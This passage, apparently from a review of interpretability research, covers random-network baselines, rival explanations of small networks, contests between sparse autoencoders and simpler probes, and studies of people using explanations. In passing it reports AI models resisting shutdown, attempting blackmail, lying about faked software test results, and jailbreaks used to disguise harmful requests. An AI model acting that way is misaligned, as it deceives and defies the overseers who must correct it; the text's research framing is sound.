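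To separate these features from more interesting ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many words but still had accurate descriptions. In random models, features responded to only one or a few words at every layer. The autoencoders therefore found different kinds of features in trained models, but the standard score didn't reflect this difference.

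Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models, and their paper's title now reflects this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether autoencoders beat random baselines, still cites the paper by its earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which implies that the problem is the method rather than the score. Heap and colleagues' evidence comes from one family of models and one kind of text. In chess, other researchers found that autoencoders did much better on trained networks than on random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many meaningful concepts correspond to rare words, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

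### A test with twenty random networks

A researcher can turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained model with some accuracy. She makes B copies of the model with random weights, trains a new probe on each copy, and counts how many of these probes do at least as well. The *Dead Salmons* paper computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

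If training had made no difference, the trained model would be just one more random copy. With 20 random copies, each of the 21 models would be equally likely to come first, so the chance that the trained model comes first by luck is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the smallest p-value possible with 20 copies, and it is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random copy matches the trained model, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

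The multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study can recur here. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so a researcher who tests each separately runs 12 tests. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0042, and she would need at least 239 random copies to reach it. She could use fewer copies by comparing the best layer of the trained model with the best layer of each random copy, which is a single test.

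*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time.

| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Layers better, most of all in the middle | Only the middle layers better |
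| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia | Much better from the embeddings onwards | Final layers clearly better |

The probe's accuracy on sentiment was poor evidence of what BERT had learned, because individual words reveal the tone of most film reviews and even a random copy does well. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the trained model's advantage over the random copy grew in later layers.

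In the test on places, the random copies kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so the comparison measured only what the later layers add. The probe could already predict about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, while the trained layers did better. If the embeddings had also been random, the comparison would have tested whether training as a whole had any effect. Researchers therefore have to say which null model they used and why.

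The paper slightly overstates its case in claiming that no dead-salmon results can remain after a comparison with fully random copies. A test at the 5% level still lets through up to one in twenty false results. Passing the test is also not enough, as the paper acknowledges, because the model may not use the information that training put in it.

### 45,543 accounts of one small network

Null models can expose an explanation of something the network hasn't learned. They don't help when the network has learned the task and several incompatible explanations pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations.

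The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues listed its circuits, then tested each one by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. Of these circuits, 85 did so perfectly.

They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Consider a neuron that adds the two inputs:

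| Inputs | Neuron's value | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | on |

The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" with the lower threshold and "both inputs are 1" with the higher one. The neuron alone doesn't determine which threshold is right. An interpretation of the neuron also has to fit the neurons before and after it, which rules out many interpretations, but each of the 85 circuits still had 535.8 consistent ones on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

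The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons whose values could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. They checked matches with the swap tests of causal abstraction. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so the network passed as an implementation of both.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

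These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits may differ by only one unimportant connection, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so an explanation has little behaviour to account for. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the fall was no longer significant beyond four gates. A large language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, so it may allow fewer rival explanations.

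The problem of rival explanations may not disappear in larger networks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Sutter and colleagues' theorem on flexible mappings also applies to large networks. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

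### When more data cannot settle the matter

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind could single out one value. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the agreed tests, ignoring harmless differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

The *Dead Salmons* paper, from the same research unit in Grenoble, gives a simpler example than XOR. The input X is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Suppose someone proposes that A carries the signal. To test this, we set B to 0, and the output is still correct for every input. But the same kind of test also supports the explanations that B alone carries the signal and that A and B carry it together.

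All three accounts are correct on every input, so testing more inputs cannot distinguish them. Preferring the simpler account does not help choose between A alone and B alone, because they are equally simple. But we can rule out one account by intervening on the network. If X is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas the account in which only B matters predicts 0.

Suppose X is 0 half the time, and we test each account's predictions equally often in five cases: when the network runs normally, and when we force A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1. Each account's error is the share of its predictions that are wrong.

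| Account | Error on normal runs | Error over all five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron matters | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Only A matters | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both matter | 0 | 0 |

The extra questions rule out all but one account. If a safety team believed that A alone produced a dangerous behaviour and disabled A, B would keep the behaviour going. The example is easy because we know which neurons to force. In a large network, backup components may act only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal them.

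### The proposed procedure

The *Dead Salmons* paper wants researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. In outline, it asks them to do the following:

1. Declare the questions the explanation should answer, and on which inputs. In the example, these are the five questions about X, A and B.
2. Declare which explanations are admissible, such as circuits, linear probes or the four accounts in the table.
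3. Choose a measure of error for the answers.
4. Report the error that remains for the best explanation. If it is high, none of the admissible explanations is good.
5. Report the uncertainty, including how far the result changes with other data or random seeds, and list all the explanations that fit equally well.
6. Compare the result with null models and say which one was used.

The average error is

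L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

where e is the explanation and D is the measure of error. Many familiar scores have this form. For a probe, the questions concern a label such as sentiment, the admissible explanations are simple classifiers, and the error is how often they are wrong. For the swap tests of causal abstraction, the usual accuracy score is one minus L.

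A researcher can still choose questions that favour her preferred explanation. The procedure doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see which questions she chose. It also makes it easier to spot when she drops questions to claim that only one of several perfect explanations is left. Dropping questions can't rule any of them out, because an explanation that answered all the original questions correctly also answers the remaining ones correctly.

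Most of these steps take little extra computation. Researchers don't have to retrain the original model, and they can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. Some null models, such as shuffled labels, need at most one extra run of the network. The fifth step takes the most work. Méloux and colleagues could list every rival explanation only because their networks were tiny. For a large model, a researcher can usually report only the rivals she happened to find.

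### How much theory the tests required

The saliency and autoencoder results are good evidence for the pragmatists' approach. Researchers found the faults by running existing methods on networks with random weights, without a definition of explanation or a theory of how networks compute. Modified methods and better scores followed quickly. Even the rival explanations of XOR came from a computer search, and the small proofs about A and B came afterwards.

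But researchers kept making the same mistake. Those working on probes were comparing them with random networks by 2018, the year of the saliency tests, yet Heap and colleagues still had to argue in 2025 that the comparison should be routine for autoencoders. With a shared standard, autoencoder researchers would probably have adopted it sooner. This supports foundations in the sense of agreed tests, which Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly want, but it doesn't particularly support a theory of how networks compute.

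The paper answers several likely objections, including the view that better methods will solve these problems. It argues that many improvements so far, such as limits on probe size and random baselines, are standard statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is largely true of the cases it lists, but it doesn't show that naming the common principle first would have produced the improvements faster.

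Realists believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that research should find it. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so they should care about identifiability more than anyone. This is a serious demand for someone with Gao's ambitions. Wu and colleagues' work on group-operation networks suggests that it might be met, since close study of the weights reconciled two rival accounts.

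The paper is closest to the pragmatists, since it also judges explanations by whether they help people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues likewise allow that several explanations may be acceptable if they all serve the purpose. The *Dead Salmons* paper adds only that a practical benchmark can also produce false discoveries if it lacks a null model and an estimate of uncertainty, and a pragmatist has little reason to object to that. If a probe is meant to catch harmful requests and does so reliably on new ones, it doesn't matter much whether a probe on a random network would also work, except that the simpler system might need fewer resources. If the probe is meant to show what the model has learned, comparing it with a probe on a random network is essential.

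The paper exempts studies of whether people understand explanations, and exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. The exemption for exploratory work could be broad, because it covers a researcher who browses an autoencoder's features for something interesting. It stops applying when she reports that a feature represents deception and someone else starts to rely on that finding.

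## Contests between interpretability methods and simpler ones

Comparing a method's results with those from a random network shows whether it has found something that training put there, but not whether the finding is useful. To test usefulness, researchers choose a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests to a chatbot. They run the interpretability method and some simpler alternatives on the same data and compare the scores. The usual alternatives are linear probes, prompting (telling a model in words what to do) and fine-tuning (training a model further on examples). If a simpler alternative does as well, researchers need some other reason to use the interpretability method.

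The contests that changed the most minds involved sparse autoencoders. Until 2025, the evidence that autoencoders helped with practical tasks came mostly from single worked examples, and the alternatives in those examples were not always strong.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested every method on two tasks with the same list of concepts. The tests covered two layers in each of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, the paper drew 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the published names of autoencoder items. Every concept therefore had an item that supposedly represented it, which should have helped the autoencoders.

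The first task was to detect the concept in a passage. Some passages were deliberately hard because they used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it.

The second job was to steer the model so that it worked the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

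score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best form of fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
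| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same team | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder item with the right name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder item chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The autoencoders' average steering score of 0.165 means that at least five in six answers failed completely on at least one of the three criteria, because the lowest possible score above zero is 1. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders' score barely improved.

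A method that detects a concept well may not steer well. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the autoencoder feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Saying that a method "finds" a concept is therefore ambiguous, and someone who defines the goal as detection may pick a method that steers poorly.

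A high detection score on this test is weak evidence about what a network represents. A program that only counted words scored 0.914 without access to the model, because the language model that wrote the test passages tended to use words that revealed the concept. The steering result also depends on the names given to the autoencoder items. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic naming often describes single words and misses abstract ideas, and that this explains at least part of the autoencoders' poor performance.

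### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a contest on a task closer to safety: detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful, even when the request was disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording that tricks a model into complying. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

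The data also included harmless prompts that looked harmful. For example, a user might quote a dangerous request and ask only how many words it contains. In the test set, the user might instead ask the model to repeat the request in capital letters. A probe that had only learned to react to alarming words would wrongly flag these prompts as harmful.

The researchers expected autoencoders to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful items from an autoencoder's dictionary should be less likely to do so.

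The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder item couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 items it did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

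The autoencoders did help the team find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team found them by looking at the few features that the sparse probes relied on. It removed these differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder, which broke activations into clear concepts and left nothing out, might not produce probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he had never seen strong reasons to expect that. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept may be close to the human concept of harmful intent but not identical to it. A method that correctly found the model's concept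 would then lose to a probe trained directly on the human one. The commenter suggested testing whether autoencoders help to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

This is a good objection to treating the result as proof that autoencoders fail to find a network's concepts. It weakens the practical conclusion less, because a developer who wants to catch harmful requests should still use the linear probe. Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He said autoencoders had failed on several tasks and had known technical faults, and their few successes seemed contrived or consisted of discovering something new. He would have been content if they had come close to the linear probe, but the gap was large.

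Marks added that such results may count against interpretability in general, not just autoencoders. He doesn't consider a linear probe an interpretability method when someone uses it only as a classifier and never examines the direction it finds. On that view, the contest showed that the task didn't require interpretability.

### Adding autoencoders to an existing toolkit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes in conditions where ordinary ones might struggle: scarce data, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and a change between the training data and the test data. They hoped that a dictionary of meaningful items would help most there.

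Autoencoder probes did win on some datasets, but any method compared with several others on many datasets will win occasionally, if only by luck. The researchers therefore asked whether adding autoencoder probes to ordinary probes would improve results. They found no way of combining the two that consistently beat a combination of ordinary probes alone.

They also checked whether autoencoders were better at finding spurious correlations and faults in datasets, but simple alternatives gave similar results. This weakens the one success in the DeepMind contest, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they could plausibly have found the brackets without an autoencoder. However, the two studies are not independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

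In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the paper, the team reports that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried harder to find a good alternative, and then the advantage vanished. They had hoped autoencoders would do better, so bias probably doesn't explain the negative result. Their experience is also a reason to distrust earlier successes in which nobody had tried as hard to find an alternative.

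There are exceptions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites a study in which autoencoders seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information in text, although they did worse when the text was only in English. In another study, they were better at preventing a model from writing a certain kind of search pattern in code.

### What changed in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed the AxBench result. They suspected that the autoencoder items had poor names, so they renamed them using data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they named an item "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere. They kept only the 50 best matches for each site, then steered the larger Gemma 2 model with these items and scored the answers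 as AxBench does.

On several sites, the autoencoders now did about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still worse than prompting. Although Jørgensen and Hansen had chosen the items' names mainly from correlations, the items usually had the effect their names suggested. Filtering for items likely to affect the output made only a modest difference.

This comparison is more favourable to autoencoders than the original one. AxBench started with a random list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that the autoencoder represented best. They also took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used other concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have done better too. Their procedure also requires labelled data, which simpler methods could use too, such as taking the difference between average activations.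 Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

Another 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, confirmed the doubts. It trained four leading kinds of autoencoder on artificial data made from a known list of features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced around 71% of the variation in the data. A few common features can account for most of the variation, so an autoencoder can get a respectable reconstruction score while missing nearly all the others.

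### A distant goal and a task for today

In December 2025, the DeepMind team published the general lesson it drew from these contests in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda once hoped for a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, writes that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of that hope "probably dead".

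The team advises researchers to start with a distant goal, which it calls a North Star, and to find a proxy task that shows progress towards it. If the aim is to catch an AI system that secretly works against its developers, one North Star would be to detect deception in future systems. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers can test whether a method detects lies that today's models tell without special prompting, for example when a user asks whether the model faked software test results. They would first have to find such cases and establish that the model was lying.

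Researchers should then start with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, steering it, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, or training a probe. When investigating why a model had resisted being shut down, the team read the model's reasoning, tested the resulting explanation by changing the prompt, and stopped there because that was enough. The team would welcome a more complicated method from any source, including ambitious reverse-engineering, if it demonstrably did better on a task that mattered. But it wants researchers to develop new methods only after the standard ones have failed and they have found out why.

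Researchers can start some projects without a task and follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways. They should then look for a test that doesn't depend on interpretability concepts. For example, a prediction that steering with a dictionary item will change how often the model attempts blackmail is stronger evidence than a claim that the item represents awareness of being tested. If they can't find a test, they should usually drop the project, or extend the time once at most.

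The team says it would have learned more from its 2024 work on autoencoders if it had taken this approach. It hoped autoencoders would translate any activation into readable parts, but it measured progress by the reconstruction error for a given number of active items. In the first six months after the 2023 paper that made autoencoders popular, it learned little about whether that hope was realistic.

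The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering the unexpected. Researchers studying why models invent facts found dictionary items that seemed to be active only when the model had information about the person or thing in question. Increasing or decreasing the items' activity made the model invent answers to questions it would have declined, or decline simple questions it could answer. Nobody could have trained a probe for these items without knowing to look for them. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead.

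This claim is plausible, but contests have tested it less than the others. In the discussion with Marks, a member of the team conceded that it is still unclear whether autoencoders help researchers form better hypotheses than simpler techniques do.

### Two lessons from the same year

Both sides can cite this episode as support. To the pragmatists, it shows that empirical feedback can correct a field without theory. A few contests changed their minds after a year of reconstruction scores had not, and they didn't need to define a "feature" to run them. To someone who agrees with Moshkovitz and colleagues, the team lost a year because it was improving a method without a definition of success.

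These claims are largely the same, because a proxy task also defines success in advance. A project that adopts a proxy task comes close to meeting the strictest requirement in the ICML paper's checklist, which is that an experiment could refute the project's claims.

An exchange under the DeepMind post shows how close the two positions can be. A reader complained that the team's new training penalty, which discouraged items that were active very often, was ad hoc. One of the researchers answered that ad-hoc definitions are a problem, but that ad-hoc training procedures have often worked well in machine learning, provided that the final measure captures what people care about. The reader agreed, but doubted that the automatic interpretability scores did. Heap and colleagues had good evidence for that doubt, because in many settings such scores were about as high for random networks as for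 trained ones.

The two sides disagree about where the measure should come from. Testing a method on a task gives a practical answer quickly but may not explain it. Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for their negative result. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could have worked as intended, or it may have one that the autoencoder missed. These possibilities call for different responses, but the contest can't show which is right. AxBench has a similar problem, because it tested autoencoders together with the names given to their features, and Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results by changing the names.

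A definition of success can lead to a more informative test. If success means recovering the true features, researchers can build data with known features and count how many an autoencoder finds, as they did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. However, this test assumes that real networks also have a list of true features, which Smith and colleagues doubt. The paper also came after the contests, and it cites the growing number of failures on practical tasks as the reason for the test. Researchers found the problem through those tasks, and the definition later helped them explain it.

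Heeding earlier criticism might also have saved time. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate held soon after the first results with learned dictionaries, one participant objected that such work explained little of a model's performance and wasn't yet useful. The field thus had at least two possible measures of success, but the DeepMind team was mostly optimising a third. This suggests that the field needed to insist on a meaningful measure more than it needed advances in theory.

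Autoencoders also had a theory behind them. Researchers built them on two hypotheses, that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations and that networks pack in more concepts than they have dimensions. Autoencoders are therefore a poor example of waste that a theory of networks would have prevented. A better theory might have prevented it, but researchers committed to a plausible theory still needed contests to find out how little it had delivered.

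Nanda's team would judge a theory of networks as it would any method, by its results on tasks. There are some such results. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of language model. Gao, by contrast, wants to support the search for understanding before it produces such results.

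### Objections to proxy tasks

A proxy task can stop tracking the goal once researchers optimize for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the pragmatic approach but identifies this as the risk present throughout it. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now", which might get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every careful liar.

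They reply that researchers should keep looking for differences between the proxy and the goal, test on new kinds of data, and replace the task when it no longer fits. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the people who chose the task and have invested in it. The AxBench researchers found the problem because they included a word counter, so a deliberately crude competitor may be a better safeguard than good intentions. A reconstruction score is also a proxy, and researchers can overoptimise it just as easily.

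*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field with one scoreboard for understanding and another for task results will not keep both for long, because "the metric one eats the other". Its example is a recent type of method in which a model describes activations in words. Readers can't trace which part of the activation produced the description, and the model may describe thoughts that were never there. The post argues that such methods fail on both scoreboards and that researchers should commit to one.

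Nanda and colleagues answer that a task can measure understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model deceives users can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception, then try it. They can also hide a goal in a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. These are good tests, but they only measure understanding that leads to a prediction somebody can check now. Gao hopes that understanding will carry over to very different systems, which is hard to test this way.

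A method that gives real insight may also lose to one that gives none. Prompting won the steering contest partly because developers train models to follow instructions, and reading a model's reasoning works only as long as the written reasoning is accurate. Both may fail on a future system that is deceptive. The team accepts that simple methods may not always suffice, and suggests building the difficulty into the task. For example, researchers could let only a weaker model read the outputs of the model under study, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than they are. Few of the contests so far have included such a handicap, so they are much better evidence about current models than about deceptive or more capable future ones.

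Marks describes another case in which a simple method may be unavailable. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender, and no labelled data exist that would separate gender from profession. He and his colleagues removed the influence of gender by finding the relevant autoencoder features and switching them off by hand. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, which makes him less confident that the technique would work on harder ones. He still thinks interpretability could solve such problems where almost nothing else could. A member of the DeepMind team doubted that they would often arise in practice, since people could usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

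A two-week limit may discourage work that needs longer to produce results, which is part of the wider case for curiosity-driven research. The team concedes that this might be true and that its members disagree about how much such work to support. It describes the limit as a point at which to decide whether to continue, and allows more time for projects such as new network designs. It wants some of the field to do undirected research but thinks too many researchers already prefer it, though it admits this is hard to measure.

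The team's own example of successful exploration didn't keep to the limit. In a project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, researchers spent a month or two exploring the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then took on the task of using it to make the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Nanda and colleagues think the project might not have succeeded if it had started with concrete tasks. They attribute the exception to the group's good judgement and its early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make. Most researchers don't have that access, and they can't know in advance whether their judgement is good enough.

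## Studies of people who use explanations

Most comparisons of explanation methods don't involve the people who are supposed to read the explanations. But many of the field's promises are about helping people, such as helping a doctor know when to overrule a model or an engineer find a fault in the data. Researchers can test these promises by giving explanations to some people and not to others, then comparing their decisions. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used much simpler models than today's, but they revealed problems that a more faithful method wouldn't necessarily solve.

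### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then added some of these problems to data from the 1994 US census and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

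Eleven data scientists explored a model using either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can be read directly. They answered questions about six common problems and recognised 2.5 of them on average. Four were suspicious of a jump at age 38, and only one noticed that three job categories all meant "federal employee". Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, a problem people can see without a tool.

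Even so, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw the tools' real charts. Others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident in the model than the others, but they judged it about as ready for deployment as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Across all the groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying it. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half didn't understand them at all.

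These results call for caution about the survey of 34 practitioners, most of whom found explanations helpful. Self-assessment has some value, since people who felt sure they understood the charts did read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But people found the scrambled explanations about as reasonable as the real ones, so they may be able to judge whether they can read a chart but not whether the chart is right.

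SHAP's axioms didn't prevent this misuse, since they constrain the scores but not how people read them. People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models. However, the tools drew different charts and explained different models, though the models were about equally accurate, so the study can't show which difference helped. It also didn't compare SHAP with a method that lacked axioms.

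### A readable formula and an absurd apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models more directly. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used two or eight features. Both versions made the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

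People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, a kind of test Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested for laypeople. But these participants followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although in the first experiment everyone would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. The result was the same when the researchers divided all the prices by ten.

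In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination was unusual. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

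A model can therefore pass one reasonable test of interpretability and fail another. A researcher who measured only how well people predict the model's output would have recommended the two-feature formula and missed the harm it did when the model was badly wrong.

This counts against the claim that readable models automatically make people better at catching mistakes, but not against every argument for readable models. The researchers designed the absurd apartment by looking at the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. They would have had more trouble finding this weakness in a black box. A readable formula may help an inspector who studies the model in advance more than a user who handles one case after another.

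### Advice that people accept too readily

Several earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the system in almost all of these experiments was more accurate than people working either alone or with its help. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the system alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that made people defer to the system would have improved their results, whether or not they understood its reasons.

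Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The researchers compared people who saw the system's advice and its confidence with people who also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews and was a written argument for the law school questions.

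In every condition with AI advice, people and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly increase the benefit. They often made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose the advice is right in 80 cases out of 100, and each case has only two possible answers:

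| | Confidence only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 74 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 84 |

The explanation makes people trust the system more, but it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations written by experts, the kind of baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the two review tasks and found that the experts' explanations changed accuracy by about 0 percentage points in both, with a 95% confidence interval of −1 to 1. If even experts' explanations don't help with a task, a better algorithm probably won't either. The problem may be the choice of task, and researchers who compare only algorithms can easily miss that.

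### Evidence from generative AI

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results on people working with AI, mostly systems that predated generative AI. According to Guo and colleagues, roughly half of the studies provided explanations, and these didn't significantly improve decisions.

A newer analysis by the same team suggests otherwise. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments involving generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The gain was larger when the AI system provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

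But this is weak evidence that explanations caused the improvement. The researchers compared experiments that differed in many other ways, such as the task and the participants. They tested several characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat such differences as ideas for future experiments. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains, which can mean that disappointing results went unpublished. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

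Comparing people who use AI with people alone is also a problem, because a gain could come from accepting more advice from a superior system, as in the experiment with hotel reviews. In the 171 results that also include the AI system's performance alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues report larger gains over people alone when the system gave explanations, but no corresponding improvement on this stricter measure.

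The finding is also weak evidence about SHAP or sparse autoencoders. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, which most of the older experiments used. A chatbot's explanation may be just more text it has written, with no guarantee that it describes how the chatbot reached its answer.

### The most an explanation could add

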